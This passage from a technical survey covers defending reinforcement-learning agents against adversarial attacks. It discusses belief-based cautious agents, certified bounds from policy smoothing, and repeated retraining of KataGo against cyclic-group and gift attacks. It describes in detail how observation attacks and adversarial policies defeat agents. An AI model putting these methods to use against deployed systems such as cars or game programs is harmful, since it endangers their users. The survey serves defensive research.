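The agent then applies its move to every cell in the belief, which becomes A4, B3, B4 and C4. The agent is actually in C4. If the attacker reports D4, only C4 fits both the report and the belief, so the agent learns where it is. If the attacker reports B4, all four cells remain possible. A good attacker therefore has to consider what each report would reveal.

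Sun and Zheng's agent is also cautious while it learns. It moves its estimate of each action value towards this target:

target = R + γ · max over a′ of min over m in M′ of Q(m,a′)

Here M′ is the belief at the next step. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest value in the true next state.

### Caution with neural networks

An agent can't list every possible state in a larger task, so Sun and Zheng approximated the belief. In a continuous maze, a network with memory produced 30 guesses at the agent's true position from its past observations and actions. In two Atari games, a diffusion model produced four cleaned-up versions of the current screen, without using the history.

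In the maze, the agent needed to both use its history and act cautiously. Under a PGD attack with a radius of 0.5, the agent that did both scored 176, compared with 46 for an ordinary agent that trusted a single guess of the true state and −71 for a cautious agent that ignored its history.

In Pong, most of the benefit came from cleaning the image. At a radius of 15/255, an ordinary agent with cleaned images scored 18.8 against PA-AD, and adding caution raised that only to 19.3. The complete agent lost little when nobody attacked, scoring 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway. But it processed only 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for an agent trained with a smoothness penalty. A faster diffusion model raised the complete agent's speed to 93 frames per second.

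Sun and Zheng also proved a limit on how far the return can fall below the best return without an attacker. The limit depends on twice the attack radius ε, because the attacker can shift the observation by ε and the agent considers states within a further ε of what it sees. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the resulting error by 19,900, so it guarantees very little in practice.

### Does the protection come from training or from the test-time rule?

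Sun and Zheng's method uses caution both in learning action values and in choosing actions. If the learned values alone provided the protection, a designer could train the agent cautiously and then deploy it with the greedy rule, which needs less computation. Venkatesh, working with Sun and Zheng, later tested this by separating the two uses of caution.

They introduced a second training method, PB-GT, in which the agent acts cautiously under attack while collecting experience but learns from the ordinary target. They then tested each method's values with both the cautious and greedy rules.

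On the 5×5 grid, they repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. They trained 21 attackers, added a condition with no attack, and recorded each agent's worst return across the 22 conditions. The table gives averages over the seeds. The fourth column uses attackers trained against the same combination of values and rule.

| How the agent learned its values | Test-time rule | No attack | Attackers trained against this combination | Worst of 22 conditions |
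|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Cautious target | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Cautious target | cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Neither special training method gave much protection with the greedy rule. For agents trained on the cautious target, switching to the cautious rule raised the worst return from −976 to −744, and 448 of the 500 did better. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the test-time rule.

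The grid averages alone don't fully support that conclusion. Switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to the cautious rule added 102 points, and then switching to the cautious target added another 104. The cautious target therefore helped about as much as the cautious rule, but only for agents that also used that rule.

The other two tasks support the conclusion more clearly. On a continuous version of the grid, the cautious rule raised the average return under learned attackers from −15 to about 0 for agents trained on the cautious target, and from −18 to 2 for PB-GT agents. Training on the cautious target gave no additional benefit there, but this comparison used only five seeds.

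On CartPole, Venkatesh and colleagues added the cautious rule to ordinary networks without retraining them. The agents kept the maximum return of 500 under random noise and under an attack that searched for harmful observations. With the greedy rule, the same networks averaged 291 under the noise and 300 under the attack. This agrees with Everett and colleagues' earlier result.

### The cost when nobody attacks

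On the 5×5 grid, an ordinary agent earned about 7 points when nobody attacked, while the fully cautious agent averaged −687. Across 50 logged seeds, 69.7% of the cautious agent's clean episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Applying the greedy rule to the same values gave a median return of 7.09, so the agent had usually learned how to reach the gold.

An agent that wanders until the step limit scores about −1,000, so an average of −744 still means failure in most cases. For 268 of the 500 agents, the worst of the 22 conditions was the one with no attack, so their worst-case scores don't measure damage from an attack.

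Venkatesh and colleagues blame the size of the belief, which averaged 3.64 cells in clean episodes. They suggest a radius of one cell is too large for such a small map, but they didn't test a larger map.

Caution alone doesn't explain the failure. With exact action values, a cautious agent on this grid would reach the gold from any starting cell with at most one wasted step, as long as its belief excluded the gold and bomb cells, which the agent can't occupy while the game is still going. PB-GT is designed to learn those exact values, yet its agents averaged −732 with the cautious rule.

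Errors in the learned values could therefore be part of the problem, because the cautious rule uses the lowest estimate, which tends to be an underestimate. The belief also starts with all 25 cells, including the gold and the bomb, and Q-learning never updates the values of a cell where the game has ended. If those values stay at zero, every good action has a lowest value of zero while the belief includes the gold cell, and the agent may have no reason to take the step that reaches the gold.

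Caution reduced the return without an attack much less in the other tasks. On the continuous grid, the cautious agent earned 3.7 without an attack, while the greedy rule earned 4.5 using the same values. Under learned attackers, the cautious agent earned 1.3 and an ordinary agent earned −18. However, Venkatesh and colleagues had chosen the radius of 0.25 after shorter trials in which larger radii did more damage to the agent's learned values, and the cautious agent's return without an attack fell as low as −21.

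On CartPole, the cautious agent kept its full clean return at a radius of 0.05, but its protection weakened quickly at larger radii. In a two-seed test where the attacker altered only the readings of the pole's angle and speed, the average return fell from 500 at a radius of 0.05 to 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15.

The cautious agent also needed more computing time per decision than an ordinary agent, taking 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid, 6.8 times as long on the 5×5 grid and about 34 times as long on CartPole, where a decision took 1.14 milliseconds.

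A larger obstacle is that the belief in all three tasks relied on exact knowledge of how the environment changes. When Venkatesh and colleagues used a learned belief on CartPole instead, the cautious agent averaged 132 without an attack and 11 against an attacker trained to defeat it. If a learned belief leaves out the true state, the agent plans for the wrong states.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) also bases its defence on beliefs about the true state, and reports strong results against attackers that plan ahead. It estimates the belief mainly from a single observation, which avoids the work of tracking a history but loses the information from past observations that helped in Sun and Zheng's maze.

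### Attackers who can see the belief

In 2024, Sun and Zheng left open how to build an attacker that exploits or manipulates the agent's belief. Venkatesh and colleagues built one by giving the attacker both the agent's true cell and a list of the cells where the agent believes it could be. Such an attacker can learn, for example, that reporting B4 keeps the agent uncertain, while reporting D4 reveals its true cell.

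The fully cautious agent averaged −159 against attackers that couldn't see its belief and −435 against those that could. For PB-GT agents with the cautious rule, the average fell from −352 to −611. A designer who had tested only against attackers that couldn't see the belief would have greatly overestimated the defence.

Even the lower figures may be too optimistic. Venkatesh and colleagues trained their grid attackers against agents from three seeds and reused those attackers on all 500, so most agents never faced an attacker trained against them. On the continuous grid and CartPole, the learned attackers had no access to the belief.

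An agent with memory may also face an attacker that uses memory. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, calculated how well an agent can do when both sides play as well as possible. In a 12-decision segment of Freeway, giving both sides memory raised the agent's value from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 without an attacker. In a small purpose-built game, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could choose false observations based on the agent's earlier action.

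Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that, in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, even a policy with memory can't be best from every starting state.

### Would caution stop a few-step attack?

None of these attackers had a step budget. Venkatesh and colleagues' attackers could report the true cell at any step, but they gained little by saving alterations. The agent loses 16 points when an attacker sends it from C5 into the bomb, but about 1,000 when an attacker traps it until the step limit.

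A greedy agent with accurate values would get a return of at least −22 on this grid if it received at most five false reports, whereas the cautious agent averaged −687 even without an attack. If only few-step attacks matter, the cautious agent would therefore be worse here than an undefended one. Caution could help more in tasks like the TORCS lap, where one mistake can lose most of the return.

Venkatesh and colleagues propose but don't test a hybrid that uses the cautious rule only when the belief is large or the best two actions have similar values, and acts greedily otherwise.

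The size of the belief may be a poor trigger for caution. On the grid, the cautious agent's belief averaged 3.64 cells without an attack and 2.53 cells under attack, so the hybrid might be cautious more often when nobody is attacking.

Using the gap between the best two actions to decide when to be cautious would work in the earlier example. Up and right are tied in B5, so the agent would switch to the cautious rule and go up. But the agent calculates the gap from an observation that the attacker chooses. If the attacker knows the rule, it can look for an observation within its radius where a harmful action appears clearly best.

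It might be safer to trigger caution based on the most that the greedy action could lose in any state in the belief. In the example, going right could lose 16 points if the agent is in C5, while going up loses nothing in any of the four cells. The agent would then be cautious only where a mistake could lose many points, but it would still have to search the belief at every step.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) offers another way to avoid constant caution. It prepares several policies in advance and adapts its choice among them while the agent is in use. Training takes about twice as long as for earlier defences. This approach could reduce the reward lost to caution when attacks are rare. It would help less against a first one-step attack, which could succeed before the agent has adapted.

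If the agent knew the attacker's step budget, N, it could also use its history more effectively. It could count how many past observations must have been false for it to be in each possible state, and rule out any state whose count exceeds N. For example, if the attacker can make only one false report, an agent that observes B5, moves up and then observes B4 must be in B4, because any other cell would require two false reports.

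On a grid where moves always have the same effect, 2N + 1 reports are enough to identify the agent's position even if N of them are false. The agent would then not need to be cautious during most of a clean episode. It would still be vulnerable at the start, before it has enough reports to compare. A car would be harder to protect this way because its movements are less predictable, so a small false shift in its reported position could look like ordinary error.

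## Guarantees against a total attack budget

An agent may withstand every attack its designer tries and still fail against another. A certificate guards against this by giving a proven lower bound on performance that holds for every attack within a stated budget. A single budget for the whole episode suits few-step attacks because it lets the attacker use all of it at one moment.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a budget of this kind. If δₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the attacker must keep to:

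√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + ⋯) ≤ B

Here ‖δₜ‖ is the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual readings. An attacker can change a single observation by the whole of B, or every observation in a 400-step lap by B/√400, which is B/20.

| Observations altered | Largest equal change to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | B |
| 2 | 0.71B |
| 5 | 0.45B |
| 400 | 0.05B |

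The designer needs a certificate for B = 2.24r to cover every attack that changes up to five observations by at most r each. Covering all 400 steps at the same radius would require B = 20r.

### How policy smoothing works

Policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in every observation before it reaches the policy. The noise partly hides the attacker's change. If a reading already varies by 0.2, a deliberate shift of 0.1 looks much like noise. The agent still needs only one pass through its network per step.

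To compute a certificate, the designer picks a return that counts as success and runs many noisy episodes without an attacker. The share of successes gives a cautious estimate, p, of the probability of success. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget:

probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

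Suppose a car succeeds on at least 95% of noisy laps, with σ = 0.2, and the attacker has B = 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and subtracting B/σ = 1 leaves 0.645. Φ(0.645) is 0.74, so the car will succeed on at least 74% of laps. This holds whether the attacker shifts one observation by 0.2 or five by 0.09 each. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows:

| B/σ | Guarantee if p = 95% | Guarantee if p = 99.9% |
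|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 74% | 98% |
| 2 | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 9% | 54% |

Repeating the calculation for many thresholds gives a lower bound on the average return. In CartPole, Kumar and colleagues bounded the probability of surviving to each of the 200 steps and added up the bounds.

### An attacker who reacts to the noise

Similar guarantees already existed for image classifiers. Their proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered one. The two sets have the same spread and differ only in their centres.

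During an episode, the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it has received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change. For example, the attacker can wait while a car holds its line, then use the whole budget when the noise makes it drift wide before a corner. Because the attack depends on the noise, the attacked observations are no longer a shifted copy of the clean ones, so the older proof fails.

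Kumar and colleagues prove their bound against this kind of attacker as follows:

1. They show that random choices don't help the attacker, who could always make whichever choice does the most damage.
2. They show that they can assume the attacker spends the full budget.
3. Working backwards from the end of the episode, they move the budget spent at later steps to earlier ones. The worst-case probability stays the same, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions and only the total size of the change matters.
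4. Eventually, the whole budget falls on one number in the first observation. The proof then only has to compare two bell curves whose centres are B apart, which gives the formula.

The worst case covers every possible task and policy with the same p, including an artificial one-step game where the reward depends on whether one reading is below a cutoff. It therefore doesn't show that the first observation is the best target on a real lap. The bound is exact in the one-step game, so improving it requires more information about the task or policy.

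The proof also requires the noise to be added after the attacker's change. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) describes an attacker limited in this way as weaker than the one most research assumes. Huang and colleagues' smallest alterations required changing the numbers just before they enter the network. An attacker able to do that could act after the noise is added, and the guarantee would then not apply.

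### Guaranteed and measured returns

Kumar and colleagues ran their tests on CartPole, Freeway, a car that has to climb a hill, and a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually in about 100 steps. They made the Atari games repeat some actions at random. Otherwise, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, which would make it immune to observation attacks.

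To save its budget, their attack altered an observation only when it could force an action whose estimated value was well below the best one, and it stopped enlarging the alteration as soon as the action changed. This is closer to a few-step attack than most tests of defences are, but the results are for total budgets, not numbers of altered observations.

In one-point Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average return was higher than the return undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was too weak.

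Later tests show how much the choice of attack matters. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) attacked their own smoothed agents at every step, changing each pixel by at most 0.05. In Freeway, ordinary PGD reduced the return only from 34 to 32, but a version that accounted for the smoothing noise reduced it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the first attack reduced the return from 47,480 to 17,740, and the second reduced it to zero. These results don't prove that Kumar and colleagues' attack was weak, because it had already averaged over 128 noise samples.

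The noise can also lower the return when there is no attack. Sun, Gao and Weng found that earlier smoothed DQN agents earned much less than unsmoothed ones without an attack, and did no better under attack. They describe the earlier methods as adding noise only after training, but Kumar and colleagues also trained with it, so the comparison may overstate how much policy smoothing lowers the return. Sun, Gao and Weng's own agent removes some of the noise with a trained denoiser, then takes the action chosen most often across many noisy copies of the observation. It scored 20.4 out of 21 in Pong without an attack.

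Policy smoothing failed to give a useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The guarantee must hold even if one alteration ruins all later rewards, but in Pong an alteration usually affects only the current point. That worst case is more realistic in driving, where a car that crashes loses the rest of the lap.

### Certifying each action or the whole return

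A designer can also certify that an attack won't change the agent's action in a given state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, provide certificates of both kinds. For actions, they average the action values over many noisy copies of the observation and compute:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averaged action values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No alteration smaller than r can change the agent's choice. Replacing q₂ with the value of a lower-ranked action gives the alteration size below which an attacker can't force that action.

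Suppose that values can range from 0 to 100 in the invented corner, where the actions have values of 50, 42 and 5. The radius is 0.10σ for the second-best action and 0.82σ for the disastrous one. An attacker with a budget of 0.5σ might therefore change the action, but could reduce its value by at most 8 points. A certificate that requires every action to stay the same would fail here, although the attack does little harm.

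An action certificate can also miss serious harm. Suppose a designer certifies 399 of the 400 actions on a clean lap. An attacker may still be able to change the remaining action and send the car into states the designer never checked. Even if the immediate loss is small, the car may be badly placed for the next corner. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* likewise points out that step-by-step certificates don't cover damage that builds up over several steps.

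Wu, Li and colleagues certify the return in two ways. The first runs whole episodes with noise, as policy smoothing does. It allows a change of ε at each of H steps, which gives a total budget of ε√H, or 20ε on the lap. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover an adaptive attacker. Kumar and colleagues' theorem does, and it gives the same formula for the median return. Their theorem would also cover a single change of size 20ε.

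The second method, CROP-LoRE, searches a tree of possible episodes. At each state, it finds every action the attacker might be able to force and follows each one to the end of the episode. The lowest return it finds is the certified lower bound. In Freeway, this bound often matched the return under an actual attack, so it was as tight as possible. In Pong, the bound was useful only for small attacks.

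The search can take exponential time. It also requires a deterministic environment and certifies only one starting state, conditions under which an agent could memorise its actions.

*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) certifies the largest attack radius at which the agent still avoids safety violations. It treats the clean return as a separate goal, on the grounds that attacks are rare and robustness matters most for critical failures. This may suit a designer who cares more about preventing failures such as car crashes than about losing reward.

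### Guarantees for cautious objectives

An average return can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended certificates to an objective that gives bad episodes more weight:

utility = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

A negative β makes the objective risk-averse. Suppose one policy always earns 10, while another earns 12 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 10.8, but with β = −0.4 its utility is 5.6, compared with 10 for the first.

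Their method builds on *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which looks for the lowest average return across all distributions of episodes that are close enough to the clean one. *ReCePS* reports tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues do, especially in Freeway. Kumar and colleagues' bound is already exact when the distribution of noisy returns is known, so any valid improvement must come from losing less tightness when estimating that distribution from a limited sample.

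Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, which, taken literally, would exclude an attack in the corner. For Euclidean budgets, Kumar and colleagues' proof covers such attacks, because it shows that delaying or spreading the attack can't produce a worse bound. Li and colleagues also state their framework for other ways of measuring the total, and for some of these, spreading the attack helps the attacker. Their experiments avoid this problem by using only the Euclidean size and the sum of absolute changes.

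Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound for agents on a lunar lander, CartPole and a machine that needs repair as it wears out, even when performance was measured by ordinary average return. For the lander, the bound improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the policy had become too cautious. In the repair task, risk-averse agents repaired the machine earlier, so a small error in its reported condition was less likely to change their decision.

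Many of the budgets were large compared with the noise. For the lander, σ was 0.05 and the budget went up to 1, or 20σ. Even if an agent succeeded in all of 10,000 noisy episodes, the success rate guaranteed by Kumar and colleagues' formula would be below 6% at a budget of 5σ. For most of the range, the certified return therefore depends almost entirely on the agent's worst possible episodes. Risk-averse training makes such episodes rarer, which may be why it helped most at large budgets.

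### How certified budgets compare with real attacks

Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 Atari frame by ε produces a Euclidean change of 84ε. With 10,000 successful test episodes and no failures, 95% confidence allows a p of about 0.9997. The guarantee then falls to 50% when B reaches about 3.4σ. This gives the least noise that could guarantee even a 50% chance of success against one altered frame:

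| Change to one frame | Euclidean size | σ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.001, as in Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.084 | 0.02 |
| Every pixel by 1/255, as in Zhang and colleagues' Pong tests | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Every pixel by 0.007, the cap in Lin, Hong and colleagues' timed attack | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| One pixel from black to white, as in Qu and colleagues' attack | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Every pixel by 0.05, as in Sun, Gao and Weng's tests | 4.2 | 1.2 |

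Covering five frames would take 2.24 times as much noise. Wu, Li and colleagues found that a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 worked best for most of the Pong agents they smoothed. That would cover only the smallest attack in the table. Agents trained with noise or a denoiser may tolerate more. In Freeway, a more forgiving game, the researchers tested values of σ up to 1, enough to cover every attack in the table except the last.

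Noise can also be large compared with the readings. In CartPole, Li and colleagues used a σ of 0.2 which, for the pole's angle in radians, is about 11 degrees, close to the 12-degree tilt that ends the episode.

### Limiting the number of attacked steps

None of these certificates directly limits how many observations an attacker may alter. The closest is from Mu and colleagues, which limits the number of actions an attacker may change. Their agent deliberately takes a wrong action with a fixed probability, so that a few forced mistakes resemble its ordinary behaviour.

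If a policy uses only its current observation, altering N observations directly changes at most N actions. A valid certificate for N changed actions would therefore cover an N-step observation attack, however large each alteration was. If the policy uses the last four frames, one altered frame could affect four actions.

This protection requires the agent to take wrong actions often, even to guard against only two altered steps. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the wrong one 10% of the time. Changing its intended action at one step can make any outcome at most nine times as likely (0.9/0.1). If the agent fails in 1% of clean episodes, it will fail in at most 9% of episodes with one alteration and 81% with two. With three, the bound exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee.

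On a 400-step lap, this agent would take about 40 wrong actions even without an attacker. If any wrong action in a 30-step corner caused a crash, the agent would crash there on 96% of laps without an attack. The method therefore works best where single mistakes do little harm, which is also where few-step attacks are least dangerous.

A designer could instead add a step budget to CROP-LoRE by counting the forced actions on each branch and allowing at most N. With three actions and 400 steps, an unrestricted search might have to cover about 10¹⁹⁰ possible laps. A budget of one altered action reduces this to at most 800 laps besides the clean one, and a budget of two to about 320,000 in total. The search would still need a deterministic simulator and a separate run for each starting state, but it would certify the policy against the kind of attack that Sun and colleagues used on the car.

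## Retraining Go programs against known attacks

Unlike a certificate, which covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, retraining a policy on one attack may not protect it against the next. Some of the most thorough tests of this come from the board game Go. From late 2022 to 2024, developers and researchers repeatedly retrained a Go program that plays better than any human, then trained new attackers against the retrained version. These attackers don't alter the program's observations, so only part of the evidence applies to few-step attacks.

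### Winning by confusing the opponent

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied an attacker that is another player in the same environment. The attacker can make only legal moves and cannot falsify what the victim observes. It wins by leading the victim into situations the victim handles badly, and the paper calls this kind of play an adversarial policy.

In one simulated game, a humanoid robot tries to run past another robot to a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, but it won 86% of games because the runner fell over without any contact. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, so the attack depended on what the runner saw.

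When the victim's policy is held fixed, finding an adversarial policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as is training an attacker that perturbs the victim's observations. Training one adversarial policy took about eight hours on four processor cores.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this blocker, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had before retraining. It tripped the runner instead of confusing it, so retraining may have fixed the first weakness and left a different one. Retraining also made the runner worse against ordinary blockers, even when it was trained against both kinds.

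### The attack on KataGo

Those robots weren't especially skilled, so a more capable agent might have been harder to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

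KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented early passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained another attacker against the version with the rule, it found a different weakness.

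This second attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the ring.

This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits, although the attacker otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. Training it took about 2,200 V100 GPU-days. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

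### Three defences, old attackers and new ones

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. For each defence, the table compares an existing attacker with one trained against the defended program.

| Defence | Existing attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Extra training for the new attacker |
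|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions (May 2024 version) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits | 293 GPU-days |
| Nine rounds of retraining | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits | 1,005 GPU-days |
| Different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 409 GPU-days |

The new attackers in the last two rows did far better even though the defended program used more search, which generally helps it. Each new attacker started from an earlier one, and the last column doesn't include that earlier attacker's training.

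### Practice on hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

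Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received over three times as much of this practice. One new attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another cyclic attack. A second attacker, which didn't rely on a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented the recapture. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

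Wu added positions from both attacks to the practice games in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. The new attacker in the table then used a larger ring to beat this version, and it still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

New attackers won 47%, 65% and 75% of games against the three successive versions of KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attackers also differed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean KataGo was getting easier to beat. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained against the May 2024 version won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained specifically against the December version won 27%. The May 2024 attacker had also needed about a quarter as much extra training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacker had an inefficient training schedule and happened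 to settle on a narrow form of the attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-built positions help only after somebody has discovered an attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting with the original cyclic attacker and a KataGo network from before Wu's changes. In each round, they retrained the program with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the program and trained the attacker against it. ATLA alternates in a similar way, but Tseng and colleagues trained each side for much longer before switching to the other.

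The final program usually beat all nine attackers it had trained against, the original and one from each of the first eight rounds. It became somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original KataGo network won 66% of games against it at 4,096 visits, although both were still far stronger than any human.

The attacker from the ninth round, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat every earlier version of the program. This suggests that the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly because they got stuck during training, not because the versions they faced were robust.

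Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without exposing them to the intermediate versions. These won 81% and 91% of games against the final program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. A designer who tested the program against only these two could have concluded that a few thousand visits made it almost safe.

All nine attackers in the series used cyclic attacks. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, but a person who knows how to stop one version can stop the others. The retrained networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

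The nine rounds of retraining took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Fixing a known weakness therefore took much less compute than finding a new one. This helps designers who can wait for attacks to appear and then respond, because anyone who wants to fix weaknesses before they are exploited must also train the attackers.

Tseng and colleagues report that the ninth attacker used 26% as much computing as the defended program. The program's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for the original KataGo network, so the percentage doesn't measure how much computing the defence itself took. Most of the remaining GPU-days went into training the attackers that the program practised against.

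### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so it analysed the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Training took 563 GPU-days, and the program won two of three games against professional players.

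The original attacker rarely beat the new program, but after retraining, the attacker won most of its games, even when the program used 65,536 visits. The team's Go expert also beat the program at that setting with a cyclic attack. The retrained attacker worked against a small convolutional program as well, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Tseng and colleagues think the cause may be self-play, because training a program only against copies of itself provides little incentive to explore unusual positions.

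*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat a convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. However, the paper doesn't test a new attacker trained against the mixed network. The original attacker had won only 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer before the attacker was retrained, so a low win rate for an old attacker is weak evidence of robustness.

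KataGo's training website added a large new network in April 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo now has a transformer design that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither announcement includes a test against a newly trained attacker. Better ordinary play doesn't establish that the weakness is gone, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger during training. The 2024 experiments therefore remain the more direct evidence on whether retraining or a new network removes the weakness.

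### What applies to few-step attacks

The Go results suggest that if a designer retrained the TORCS car on the critical point attack until that attack stopped working, we would still know little about whether a new attacker could make the car crash. Robot agents trained with ATLA were similarly vulnerable to PA-AD, but PA-AD was a new method of attack. In Go, the researchers beat the retrained programs mostly by reusing the same method and a variation on the same trick.

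After each round of retraining, the designer should therefore train several new attackers from different starting points. Some should start from attackers that worked against earlier versions, since the ninth Go attacker succeeded at levels of search where the two separately trained attackers failed.

Other parts of the Go results may not carry over, because a Go attacker has no step budget and no attack radius to limit the positions it can create. It moves on every turn and can spend dozens of moves preparing a trap. An observation attacker with a small radius has far fewer options, and sometimes a designer can rule them all out, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Pong games they checked.

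Defences that repair observations wouldn't help KataGo, because it already receives the true board position. A detector might still flag something unusual. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversarial players produced less typical activity in the victim's network than even players that moved at random. But detection would help only if the program then had a better way to choose its next move.

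Repeated retraining may also be more practical for small control tasks than for Go. If an attacker takes hours to train instead of hundreds of GPU-days, a designer can run many more rounds with a wider variety of attackers. The Go experiments don't show whether that would be enough.

Go programs are easier to defend than driving policies in one respect, because their input contains everything needed to choose a good move. If an attack falsifies a car's position data, the driving policy may lack information it needs, and retraining can't supply it.
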